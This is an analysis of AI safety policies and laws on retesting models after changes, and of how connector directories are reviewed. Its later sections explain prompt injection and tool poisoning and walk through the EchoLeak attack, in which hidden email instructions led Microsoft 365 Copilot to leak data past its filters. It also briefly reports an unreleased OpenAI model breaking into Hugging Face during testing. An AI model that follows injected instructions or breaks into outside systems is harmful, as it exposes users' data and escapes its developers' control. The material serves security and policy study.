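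A bad result also used to have firmer consequences. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and strengthen the safeguards. If it could not strengthen them, it had to restrict deployment. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead explains in the Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) decide what to do.

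Anthropic's argument for the rewrite, which has little to do with products, is that a developer who pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The same rewrite removed the old testing triggers, although a company could promise to test without promising to pause.

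### Six changes under the two policies

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with version 2 of OpenAI's. It does not cover the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or xAI. "Test required" would mean that the developer must test because of that change alone. The numbers in brackets refer to sections of each policy.

| Change | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
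|---|---|---|
| A new connector | Left to judgement, as a possible "significant new feature" (3.2) | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning opened on the API | Left to judgement, though OpenAI names it as an example (3.2) | Not mentioned |
| The same model on another cloud | Left to judgement, as a change in deployment conditions (3.2) | Left to judgement, through a review of major contracts (4, item 1) |
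| A partner's product for children | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though a major contract would get a review (4, item 1) |
| A larger computing budget per answer | Left to judgement, as elicitation methods change (3.1) | Not mentioned |
| Fewer filters for vetted users | Left to judgement (3.2 and C.1) | Left to judgement, with noteworthy changes reported afterwards (1 and 3.2) |

No entry reads "test required". Fine-tuning comes closest because OpenAI names it, but even then OpenAI requires a test only if the existing reports no longer fit. If OpenAI's testers had already tried fine-tuning Alder in March, the reports might still fit. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, testers allowed some margin for customers who would modify a model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. Anthropic also warned that its safeguards might be unable to pass adversarial testing if it let untrusted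 users fine-tune models without moderation. Version 3.4 contains neither passage.

OpenAI's main protection against the risks of larger computing budgets is its promise to use the highest-capability settings in its launch tests. If it later offers customers a setting it tested at launch, it has nothing new to test. But a customer who builds a loop that runs for days may go well beyond those settings, and AISI found that hacking scores were still rising at the largest budget it tried. OpenAI promises to follow such developments and reassess its tests "as needed", but gives no date or number.

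A children's product raises none of the dangers that these policies track. A thirteen-year-old using a homework app is no more likely to build a weapon than an adult using the chat app, so there is no reason for either framework to treat users' age as a trigger for retesting. Anthropic's review of major contracts would not change this, because the Responsible Scaling Officer checks them for consistency with the policy, which contains no rules about children.

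OpenAI can count user vetting as a safeguard by arguing that identity checks and a trusted relationship make up for weaker filters. Its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic lists filter exemptions for trusted users among its planned protections against chemical and biological weapons, and promises to keep those protections at least as robust over time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy went further, requiring the company to demonstrate that the alternative controls gave equivalent assurance. It also required the company to document how a model would meet Anthropic's standard on another company's platform, a requirement that version 3.4 does not repeat.

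### Leaving "significant" to the company

Under both policies, the company that wants to launch a product also decides whether the change is significant or noteworthy. It has an incentive to decide that it isn't, because testing costs money and may delay the launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, raises the related objection that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

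A company can also misjudge its models in good faith. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The lapse concerned monitoring during development and involved no product. But a decision to skip a retest depends on the same kind of estimate, which OpenAI got wrong despite having the best information about the model.

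Outsiders would struggle to notice a bad decision. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for major deployments and to keep an internal record of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, of which employees can request a summary. It does not promise to publish a decision that a new feature needed no test. Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders more information, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the reviewers do not assess whether its judgements were right.

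Defenders of the companies' discretion can reply that testing every small change would be unworkable. A directory of 100 connectors contains 4,950 possible pairs. Developers also frequently adjust system prompts and filters. If each adjustment required a full set of biology and hacking tests, they would probably stop making small improvements, including to safety.

Anthropic's experience supports this reply. Its first policy required an evaluation every three months. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished one three days late and said the delay had improved the work. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. This made sense because a model may fail a hurried test only because it was tested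 poorly.

Exact triggers can miss changes they don't measure. Anthropic's fourfold threshold applied to Effective Compute, which the company planned to track during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Adding a connector a year later would not have changed that figure. The vaguer wording in OpenAI's framework allows a conscientious reviewer to catch such a change, even though "significant" looks much less strict than a fourfold threshold.

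These are good reasons not to repeat every test after every change, but they don't justify a rule under which a major new connector may need no test at all. OpenAI already separates automated evaluations from deep dives, which take much more work. It could run the automated evaluations whenever a feature gives a model a new way to act, such as sending messages or making payments, and have experts investigate only surprising results. Testers could also group connectors by the permissions they give a model, so they wouldn't have to test most of the 4,950 pairs. They would still miss some dangerous combinations, but fewer than if they did no testing.

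The cost does not look prohibitive either. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, Constantin reports, and since 7 August the company has applied it whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Such monitoring can make up for some missing tests because it covers situations that no tester thought of. But it works only after the model has begun to act, and an agent that is sending money could do serious harm within 30 minutes.

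Publishing the decisions not to test would take even less effort. For each major feature, a developer could state which existing report it relied on and why that report still applied. Outside researchers could then challenge the reasoning before an incident revealed any flaws in it. A time limit between reviews would help with changes that nobody reports, including those that partners make on their own. Under Anthropic's old six-month rule, Alder, which testers saw in March, would have been due for another review in September. By then it had the mail connector and the homework app, neither of which existed in March.

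## What does the law require when a model is changed, integrated or resold?

The EU and California have turned parts of developers' safety frameworks into legal duties, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three plainly requires a developer to retest a model when somebody connects it to something new. The EU comes closest, through a code of practice that lists new tools and integrations among the reasons for reassessing a model.

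### Providers and modifiers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places separate duties on the provider of a model and the provider of a system built with it. As the model's provider, Alder's developer must document Alder and give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits (Article 53). If a model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents (Article 55).

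The homework company provides only a system, so it has none of these duties. Its duties depend on its product's purpose, and the Act's heavier product duties apply only to uses such as deciding school admissions.

A company can become a model provider by modifying somebody else's model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning needs little computation, so few partners will come near that threshold. For a model like GPT-4, crossing it would cost a partner about $17 million in computing, while a typical fine-tuning job would cost less than $500,000.

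A partner that writes a system prompt, adds a connector or builds a scaffold uses no training compute, so it stays below the threshold no matter how much it extends what the model can do. A cloud reseller that sells the model unchanged also stays below it. This spares thousands of small firms from assessing weapons risks they have no means to assess. But it also means that for nearly every integration, the only company with a duty to assess catastrophic risk is the original developer, which may not know the integration exists.

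The duties on model providers have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

### What the Code of Practice covers

Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. But signatories accept that a risk assessment should consider the software others may integrate the model into and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

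Before launch, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission. Under Measure 7.3, the report must explain the developer's "assumptions about how the model would be used and integrated into AI systems", along with the uncertainties. Under Measure 7.2, it must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which the developer's reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If Alder's developer writes in March that it expects nobody to give Alder a way to send messages, the AI Office can later compare that assumption with the products on sale. The public can't easily do the same, because signatories publish at most a summary.

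Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that suit how the developer releases and distributes the model. One example it gives is staged access, where a developer might first open the API only to vetted users and let in more as monitoring results arrive. The Code does not require developers to choose staged access over the other safeguards it lists.

Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor their models after launch. A developer that runs its own products on its model must monitor the model as part of those products, so Alder must monitor its model in its chat app. There is no matching rule for partners' products, where the developer can choose from methods such as collecting user feedback, paying for reports of flaws and recording breaches of its terms. The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the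 fewest safeguards. API access is enough, so the evaluators may never see the model with a partner's tools attached.

Measure 7.6 governs changes. A signatory must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about.
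- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) have changed materially or are about to. Further training, additional tools and more computation per answer can all have this effect.
- People use the model, or integrate it into AI systems, in materially different ways, or soon will.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
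- Something else has cast serious doubt on the earlier assessment, such as a much better method of testing.

An update requires a full risk assessment, though the developer can reuse any parts of the old one that still apply. The developer normally has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish, but if a deliberate change to the model prompted the update, it must finish before putting the change on the market. It must then send the new report to the AI Office within five business days, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version.

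Signatories must also send an updated report on their most capable models every six months. They can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

Measure 1.2 requires developers to run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, between full assessments. Each developer chooses and justifies the trigger points for these tests, and can define them by time, computing budget, who has access or affordances. A new connector could be a trigger, but a developer could also comply using only triggers unrelated to connectors.

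### OpenAI's narrower wording

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations in the EU and California. It exists alongside the Preparedness Framework, and its rules for updating a Model Report follow Measure 7.6, with some differences in wording.

| | Code of Practice, Measure 7.6 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations given as an example | Into "AI systems" | Into "OpenAI's systems" |
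| What must happen | A material change, past or expected | A material increase in risk |
| New tools and larger computing budgets | Listed as examples | Not listed |
| Deliberate changes to a model | Assessment before release | No deadline given |
| Every six months | An updated report | A decision on whether to update |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, tendencies and affordances all unchanged | No material change in capabilities |

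Read literally, the phrase "integrations into OpenAI's systems" leaves out most of what partners build. It would cover a mail connector inside ChatGPT, even one written by an outside firm, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's system. But it would leave out a bank's agent or a homework app that calls the model through the API.

The omission is less serious than it looks. The full phrase is "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems", and a partner's product could count as a use of the model. The phrase is also only an example of a general rule, which applies whenever OpenAI has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The document is a public summary of a longer framework. OpenAI signed the Code, which covers integrations into anyone's systems, and a narrower summary does not change that commitment.

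Still, the summary probably reflects where OpenAI expects to look. It can see its own products directly, but it may learn about a partner's only from a contract, an incident or the press. The Code partly allows for this. A developer has to document how others integrate its model only to the extent that it knows, and the time limit for an update runs from when the developer learns of the grounds for one.

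The six-month review could catch partners' integrations that nobody reported, because it covers the model rather than any particular product. But OpenAI's version makes a large exception for models whose capabilities have not materially changed. If a partner connects a model to an automated laboratory, the model may know no more chemistry than before, so OpenAI could conclude that the exception applies and leave the report unchanged. Under the Code's wording, the exception would not apply, because the laboratory changes the model's affordances. Both versions also cover only a developer's most capable models, so an older model drops out of the routine review once a successor arrives, even if partners keep adding tools to it for years.

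OpenAI relies mainly on checks after launch to address harmful manipulation, such as a campaign to influence an election. It considers this risk better suited to monitoring of the whole system than to model evaluations before deployment. This is sensible, because the danger depends heavily on who is running the accounts and how many people they reach. It also means that launch tests were never meant to cover this risk in the product.

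### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the law, a developer deploys such a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes API access, cloud resale and partners' products.

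The duty to report is narrower. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If a cloud reseller adds Alder to its catalogue in June, the developer has deployed Alder again but owes no second report, because the model is neither new nor modified. The reseller owes no report either, because the law applies to companies that train frontier models and counts only the computing power each company has used itself. For the same reason, a partner that fine-tunes Alder with little computing power owes no report.

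SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires every developer with annual revenue above $500 million to describe in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as its published framework, but it contains no test for this. The closest passage covers updates to Model Reports and applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act.

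A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The penalty gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also discourages precise ones. A company that wrote "any tool that can send messages is a substantial modification" would risk penalties that a company with a vaguer framework would avoid.

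A regulator could argue that adding tools through a connector modifies the "model", because SB 53 defines an AI model as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", which is closer to what Sun and colleagues call a system. But the definition of a frontier model depends on its training data and training compute, and a connector changes neither, so the developer would probably have the stronger argument.

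When the law requires a report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't prescribe particular tests. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent that empties one company's bank account is well below this level. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

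New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same definition of "deploy" and the same rule for substantially modified models as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed amendments bringing it into line with California's law on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still carried that date in late October 2026.

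New York is stricter than California in a few respects. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it after a material change, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, so a new connector would not require a renewal.

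The more important difference may be that New York creates an office that can write rules. The office could, for example, define "substantial modification" or require developers to publish more about tools. California must review its law by 1 January 2027, but according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the review covers only which developers and models count as frontier, not the meaning of "deploy" or "substantially modified".

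Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute defends this approach because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic has likewise recommended that developers update their published documentation when they substantially modify a model. The pace of change is a good reason not to write a list of tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave undefined which model changes must be disclosed, since a disclosure law can't inform anyone about a change that the developer doesn't have to disclose.

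### Voluntary testing and the bills in Congress

The United States still had no federal law on testing frontier models in early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", set up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) administers classified benchmarks, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes, and its director decides which models can take part.

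*Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. The order also expressly rules out a mandatory licensing or preclearance regime. Agencies had until 1 August to design the details of what *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) describes as a framework for engaging with the government before a model's release. A developer that added a new connector to an already released model would have no release date from which to count the 30 days.

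A second order and an industry accord followed on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is nonbinding, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor who stays on after a model launches could examine connectors added later, which a single test before release can't do. Whether these auditors do so depends on what the companies hire them to examine.

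*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, in effect formalising what the administration already does. Independent organisations would carry out the tests.
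- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, introduced in July, included model cards, audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

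Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the need to retest a model after adding a connector would depend largely on whether the connector counted as a new deployment. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could give a developer a financial reason to test a mail connector even if the act did not require it, since the developer might have to pay for harm caused by messages the model sends. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

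The bills' prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A connector six months after launch

Suppose Alder's developer launches the model in March 2027, when New York's law will be in force, and adds the mail connector to its own chat app that September. Alder still has the same weights as in March, is still the developer's most capable model, and is large enough for all these laws to apply.

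In the EU, the developer would start by checking the assumptions in its March report. If it had foreseen a mail tool and tested Alder with a dummy mailbox full of hostile emails, its reasons for accepting the risks might well still hold. If it had assumed that Alder could not contact anyone, it would probably have to reassess the model.

If the connector was a deliberate change "to a model", the developer would then have to finish the assessment before opening it. The developer could answer that the weights had not changed and that a connector is part of the system rather than the model. But under Measure 7.6, additional tools are a way of changing a model's affordances, and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The better reading is that the assessment must come before release, because otherwise a developer could give a model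 its most dangerous tool and study the consequences afterwards.

The six-month update would be due in September anyway, and the developer could not use the exception for an unchanged model because of the new tool. If the developer waited until October to add the tool, just after filing the update, the next routine update would not be due until the following March.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Triggered by | Result for the September connector |
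|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force for new models; the Code is voluntary | A model, including changes to its tools and integrations | Reassessment if the connector materially undermines the March report; routine update due |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A new or substantially modified model | New report only if the developer's own criteria treat the connector as a substantial modification |
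| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | The same, unless the new office writes a stricter rule |
| June 2026 executive order | In force, voluntary | A model's coming release | None |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Not law | Mainly a model's release or deployment | None unless Congress passes one |

The result changes little if an outside firm writes the connector and the developer lists it in a directory. The firm hasn't trained a model, so it doesn't have to produce a model report under any of these texts. The developer knows about the connector because it approved the listing, and it still has an EU duty to consider an update.

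If the homework company connects Alder to its pupils' email through the API, the developer may not be told. But the developer could often find out, because a program that offers a model tools through an API normally sends a description of each tool with the request. A developer that checked those descriptions would know that Alder could now send email.

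## Who reviews plugins, connectors and agent tools?

A connector's author writes the description that a model uses to determine what the connector can do. The companies that run connector directories check these descriptions, and some also try out the tools. They have much less control over the author's server, which can behave differently the day after a review.

### How a connector works

Suppose a user of Alder's chat app has switched on a mail connector and asks when the next school meeting is.

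1. The app places a description of each connected tool in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the information it needs.
2. Alder reads the question, chooses the mail search tool and writes a request for messages about a school meeting.
3. The app sends the request to the connector's server, which the author runs.
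4. The server searches the mailbox and returns the matching messages.
5. The app adds the messages to the context, and Alder either answers the question or calls another tool.

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes ChatGPT's plugins, which already worked in much this way. Most large developers now support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that offers tools in this format is called an MCP server, and the same server can work with several companies' models. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can pick and call them by itself. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the design of that check to each app's developers.

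### How outside text can steer the model

By the fifth step, Alder's context contains the user's question, the tool descriptions and other people's emails, all as text. If one of the emails contains an instruction, Alder may follow it as though the user had written it, which is why prompt injection works. Injected instructions are hard to filter out because, as Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025), ordinary language has no fixed format. A program can reject a date with letters in it, but a harmful instruction in an email can look like any other sentence.

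Attackers can also put instructions in a tool's description, which is known as tool poisoning. A reviewer can read the description before listing the connector, but can't read the emails a user will receive later, so a connector from an honest developer can still deliver someone else's attack.

Reddy and Gujral's paper is a case study of such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal an organisation's data by emailing one of its employees. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's hidden instructions. It would then put confidential information into its answer in a form that the employee's software sent to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

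The attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter that removed outside links from answers, and its list of approved web addresses. Aim reported it privately, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, about four months after the discovery. Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June and rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

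Testing the underlying language model could not have revealed the whole problem, because part of it lay in how Copilot displayed its answers and which Microsoft services it trusted. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft repaired the product by removing certain links and images from incoming messages, and reportedly added options to keep outside emails out of some of Copilot's work. In June 2026, researchers demonstrated another way to get data out of Copilot, this time after a user clicked a link. Microsoft also fixed that on its servers, and there were no reports of attacks, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*.

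### ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store

OpenAI reviewed the first ChatGPT plugins before listing them in its store. It required encrypted connections, a confirmation step before a plugin changed a user's data, and compliance with its content policy. It also said it would remove plugins that changed after review.

To test how well this worked, Iqbal and colleagues downloaded the descriptions and technical specifications of 268 plugins on 6 June 2023, read them by hand, and tried out the suspicious ones in ChatGPT. They found 35 plugins that could harvest users' data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account with another service, and 37 that could manipulate users. These were potential harms, sometimes the result of careless design. The researchers did not attack anyone or establish that any developer meant harm.

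Some of the examples should have been easy to spot. One plugin for managing remote computers asked users for their passwords or private keys. Two plugins had the same name and code but different hosts. Another passed review even though its description contained instructions that could take over a ChatGPT session. OpenAI told the researchers that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, and learned that at least one plugin's maker had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, but OpenAI had not fixed it.

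OpenAI later turned plugins into "Actions", which people could attach to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. It opened a store for custom GPTs in January 2024. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) collected 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions from OpenAI's store and other sites, then used a language model to sort the data each Action requested and compare it with the Action's privacy policy. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five types of data. Some collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited. Only 5.8% of all Actions clearly disclosed what they collected.

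The 5.8% figure is approximate because a language model can misread a vaguely worded policy. Dead links can be detected without a language model. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports that OpenAI required a link to a privacy policy but didn't review its contents. Of the 109 outside services in the paper's sample, only 92 had an accessible policy, and one link was a placeholder that the builder had never replaced.

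OpenAI also had trouble enforcing its rules on content. It banned GPTs that fostered romantic relationships, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several by searching for "girlfriend". Blocking the word would have helped only temporarily, because builders could have switched to a synonym. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) found that two other stores, Coze and Cici, had no usage guidelines for builders.

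### Review in today's directories

OpenAI began accepting ChatGPT apps for a new directory in December 2025, and now calls them plugins again. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the current procedure. The developer verifies their identity and proves that they control the server's web domain. OpenAI's software scans the tools, and the developer supplies a demonstration video, a test account, five tasks that the plugin should complete and three that it should refuse or handle safely. A review team then decides whether to approve the plugin.

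OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* would rule out many of the plugins that Iqbal and colleagues found. Plugins may not collect passwords, impersonate another product or hide instructions in descriptions. Developers must label each tool to show whether it only reads data, can take destructive actions or interacts with the open internet. ChatGPT can use these labels to decide which safeguards to apply, so a wrong label may weaken those safeguards.

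OpenAI has changed its policy on updates. In August 2026, a connector author called jbrodriguez asked in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* why a small change to a tool's description had not appeared in ChatGPT. A reply on OpenAI's forum said that ChatGPT used a saved copy of the reviewed description, and that any change to a tool's name or description, or to the list of tools, needed a new review. This stopped authors from replacing an approved, harmless description with an unreviewed one, but it also delayed repairs and improvements. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one author was reluctant to make small changes if approval would take another 90 days.

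OpenAI currently scans each published server every day and allows eligible changes that pass automated checks. If the scan flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the previously approved description. New tools stay unavailable until approved. This is a sensible compromise, but because the scan compares what the server declares about its tools, it would be unlikely to detect a developer who starts keeping copies of users' emails without changing the description.

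Anthropic puts one of three labels on a connector. When an author submits one to the directory, software scans it for compliance with Anthropic's rules and by default lists it as "Community". Anthropic may then select connectors that look especially useful and review them for the "Verified" label, with staff running a functional test of each tool. Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit". Users can also enter the address of a "Custom" connector, which Anthropic doesn't review. Once connected, Community tools get whatever access the user grants, as other tools do.

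Anthropic differs more from OpenAI in what happens after listing. A developer can add a tool to a listed server by deploying it, without a new submission to Anthropic. A reviewer must approve changes to the tool names shown on the listing page, but this approval covers only the page, not the server. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that there was "no scheduled re-review" of servers. The page no longer includes that phrase, and the directory policy provides for "initial and ongoing reviews" without giving a timetable. Anthropic can also remove a connector that breaks the rules. Under the process as described, a verified calendar connector could gain a tool for sending invitations before any reviewer had tried it.

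| Where users find the connector | Check before listing | Check after a change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugin store, 2023 | Review by OpenAI | OpenAI stated that it would remove changed plugins |
| GPT Store, 2024 | Privacy-policy link required, content not reviewed | Not covered by the audits |
| ChatGPT plugin directory, late 2026 | Identity check, automated scan and human review | Daily scan, with flagged changes held back |
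| Anthropic's directory, Community | Automated scan | No resubmission for new or changed tools |
| Anthropic's directory, Verified | The same scan and a functional test of each tool | No resubmission for new or changed tools |
| Custom connector in Claude | None by Anthropic | None by Anthropic |
| Official MCP Registry | Proof that the publisher owns the name | Removal of illegal content, malware, spam and broken servers |

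Both companies' directories exclude tools that transfer money, although Anthropic can make exceptions. This rule probably protects users better than a functional test would, since a payment tool can work perfectly and still pay a fraudster. But it covers only the directories, so a user who wants Claude to make payments can look for an unlisted server and add it as a custom connector.

### Servers that anyone can publish

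The official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers for any compatible app, describes its moderation as "quite permissive". Publishers must prove that they own the name they publish under, which makes impersonation harder, but the registry leaves scanning server code to others. Authors can also skip the registry and put their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

Surveys of these servers have found security flaws at different rates. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers in which 7.2% had general security vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Li and Gao examined 67,057 entries in six registries and identified 833 vulnerable servers, or about 1.2%. The first study analysed the servers' code, while Li and Gao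 concentrated on naming attacks and listing information, so the two percentages can't be compared to tell whether servers are becoming safer.

Automated scanners also make mistakes. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), a scanner flagged 41 servers as vulnerable, but the researchers checked the warnings and found that four were false. They also found six suspicious tool descriptions in one registry, four of which were demonstrations of an attack rather than real attempts. This suggests that any count of "poisoned" tools needs to be checked by hand.

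Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers while they were running. Over four rounds in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 live servers on the public internet, audited 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of the audited servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way for users to grant access without handing over a password. Some may not have needed it, for example if they offered only public information. Padilla also found 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer without access controls, which is harder to excuse.

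Padilla also found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between rounds, and interpreted this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review. A server can also disappear because its owner was experimenting or moved it. Either way, a yearly audit would miss many of these servers.

Poor security matters more when a tool can change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read information, tools that help with reasoning, and "action" tools that change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 classifications and agreed with 81% of them.

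Action tools made up 36% of published tools, but their share of use rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. These tools are the hardest to review because what they can do depends on which websites and programs the agent opens.

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. A download means that somebody installed a server, but an agent may never have called its tools. The data also leave out ready-made connectors that people switch on inside a chat app. Software tools accounted for about 90% of the downloads, so the trend mainly reflects what programmers are trying out and may overstate how often agents act on behalf of other people.

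Programmers' experiments can still show early what other users will get later. Stein notes that somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar connector the following April, and OpenAI added one in August. In the meantime, a technically skilled user could give a model access to a calendar without waiting for either company to review the connection.

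Reviewers will also have more tools to check. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Stein counted only clearly labelled traces of AI tools, so the true share is probably higher.

### Claude for Chrome

Unlike a mail connector, a browser extension can take in text from any website, and nobody can review the whole web in advance. Anthropic has instead tested how well Claude resists hostile pages and widened access to its Chrome extension in stages.

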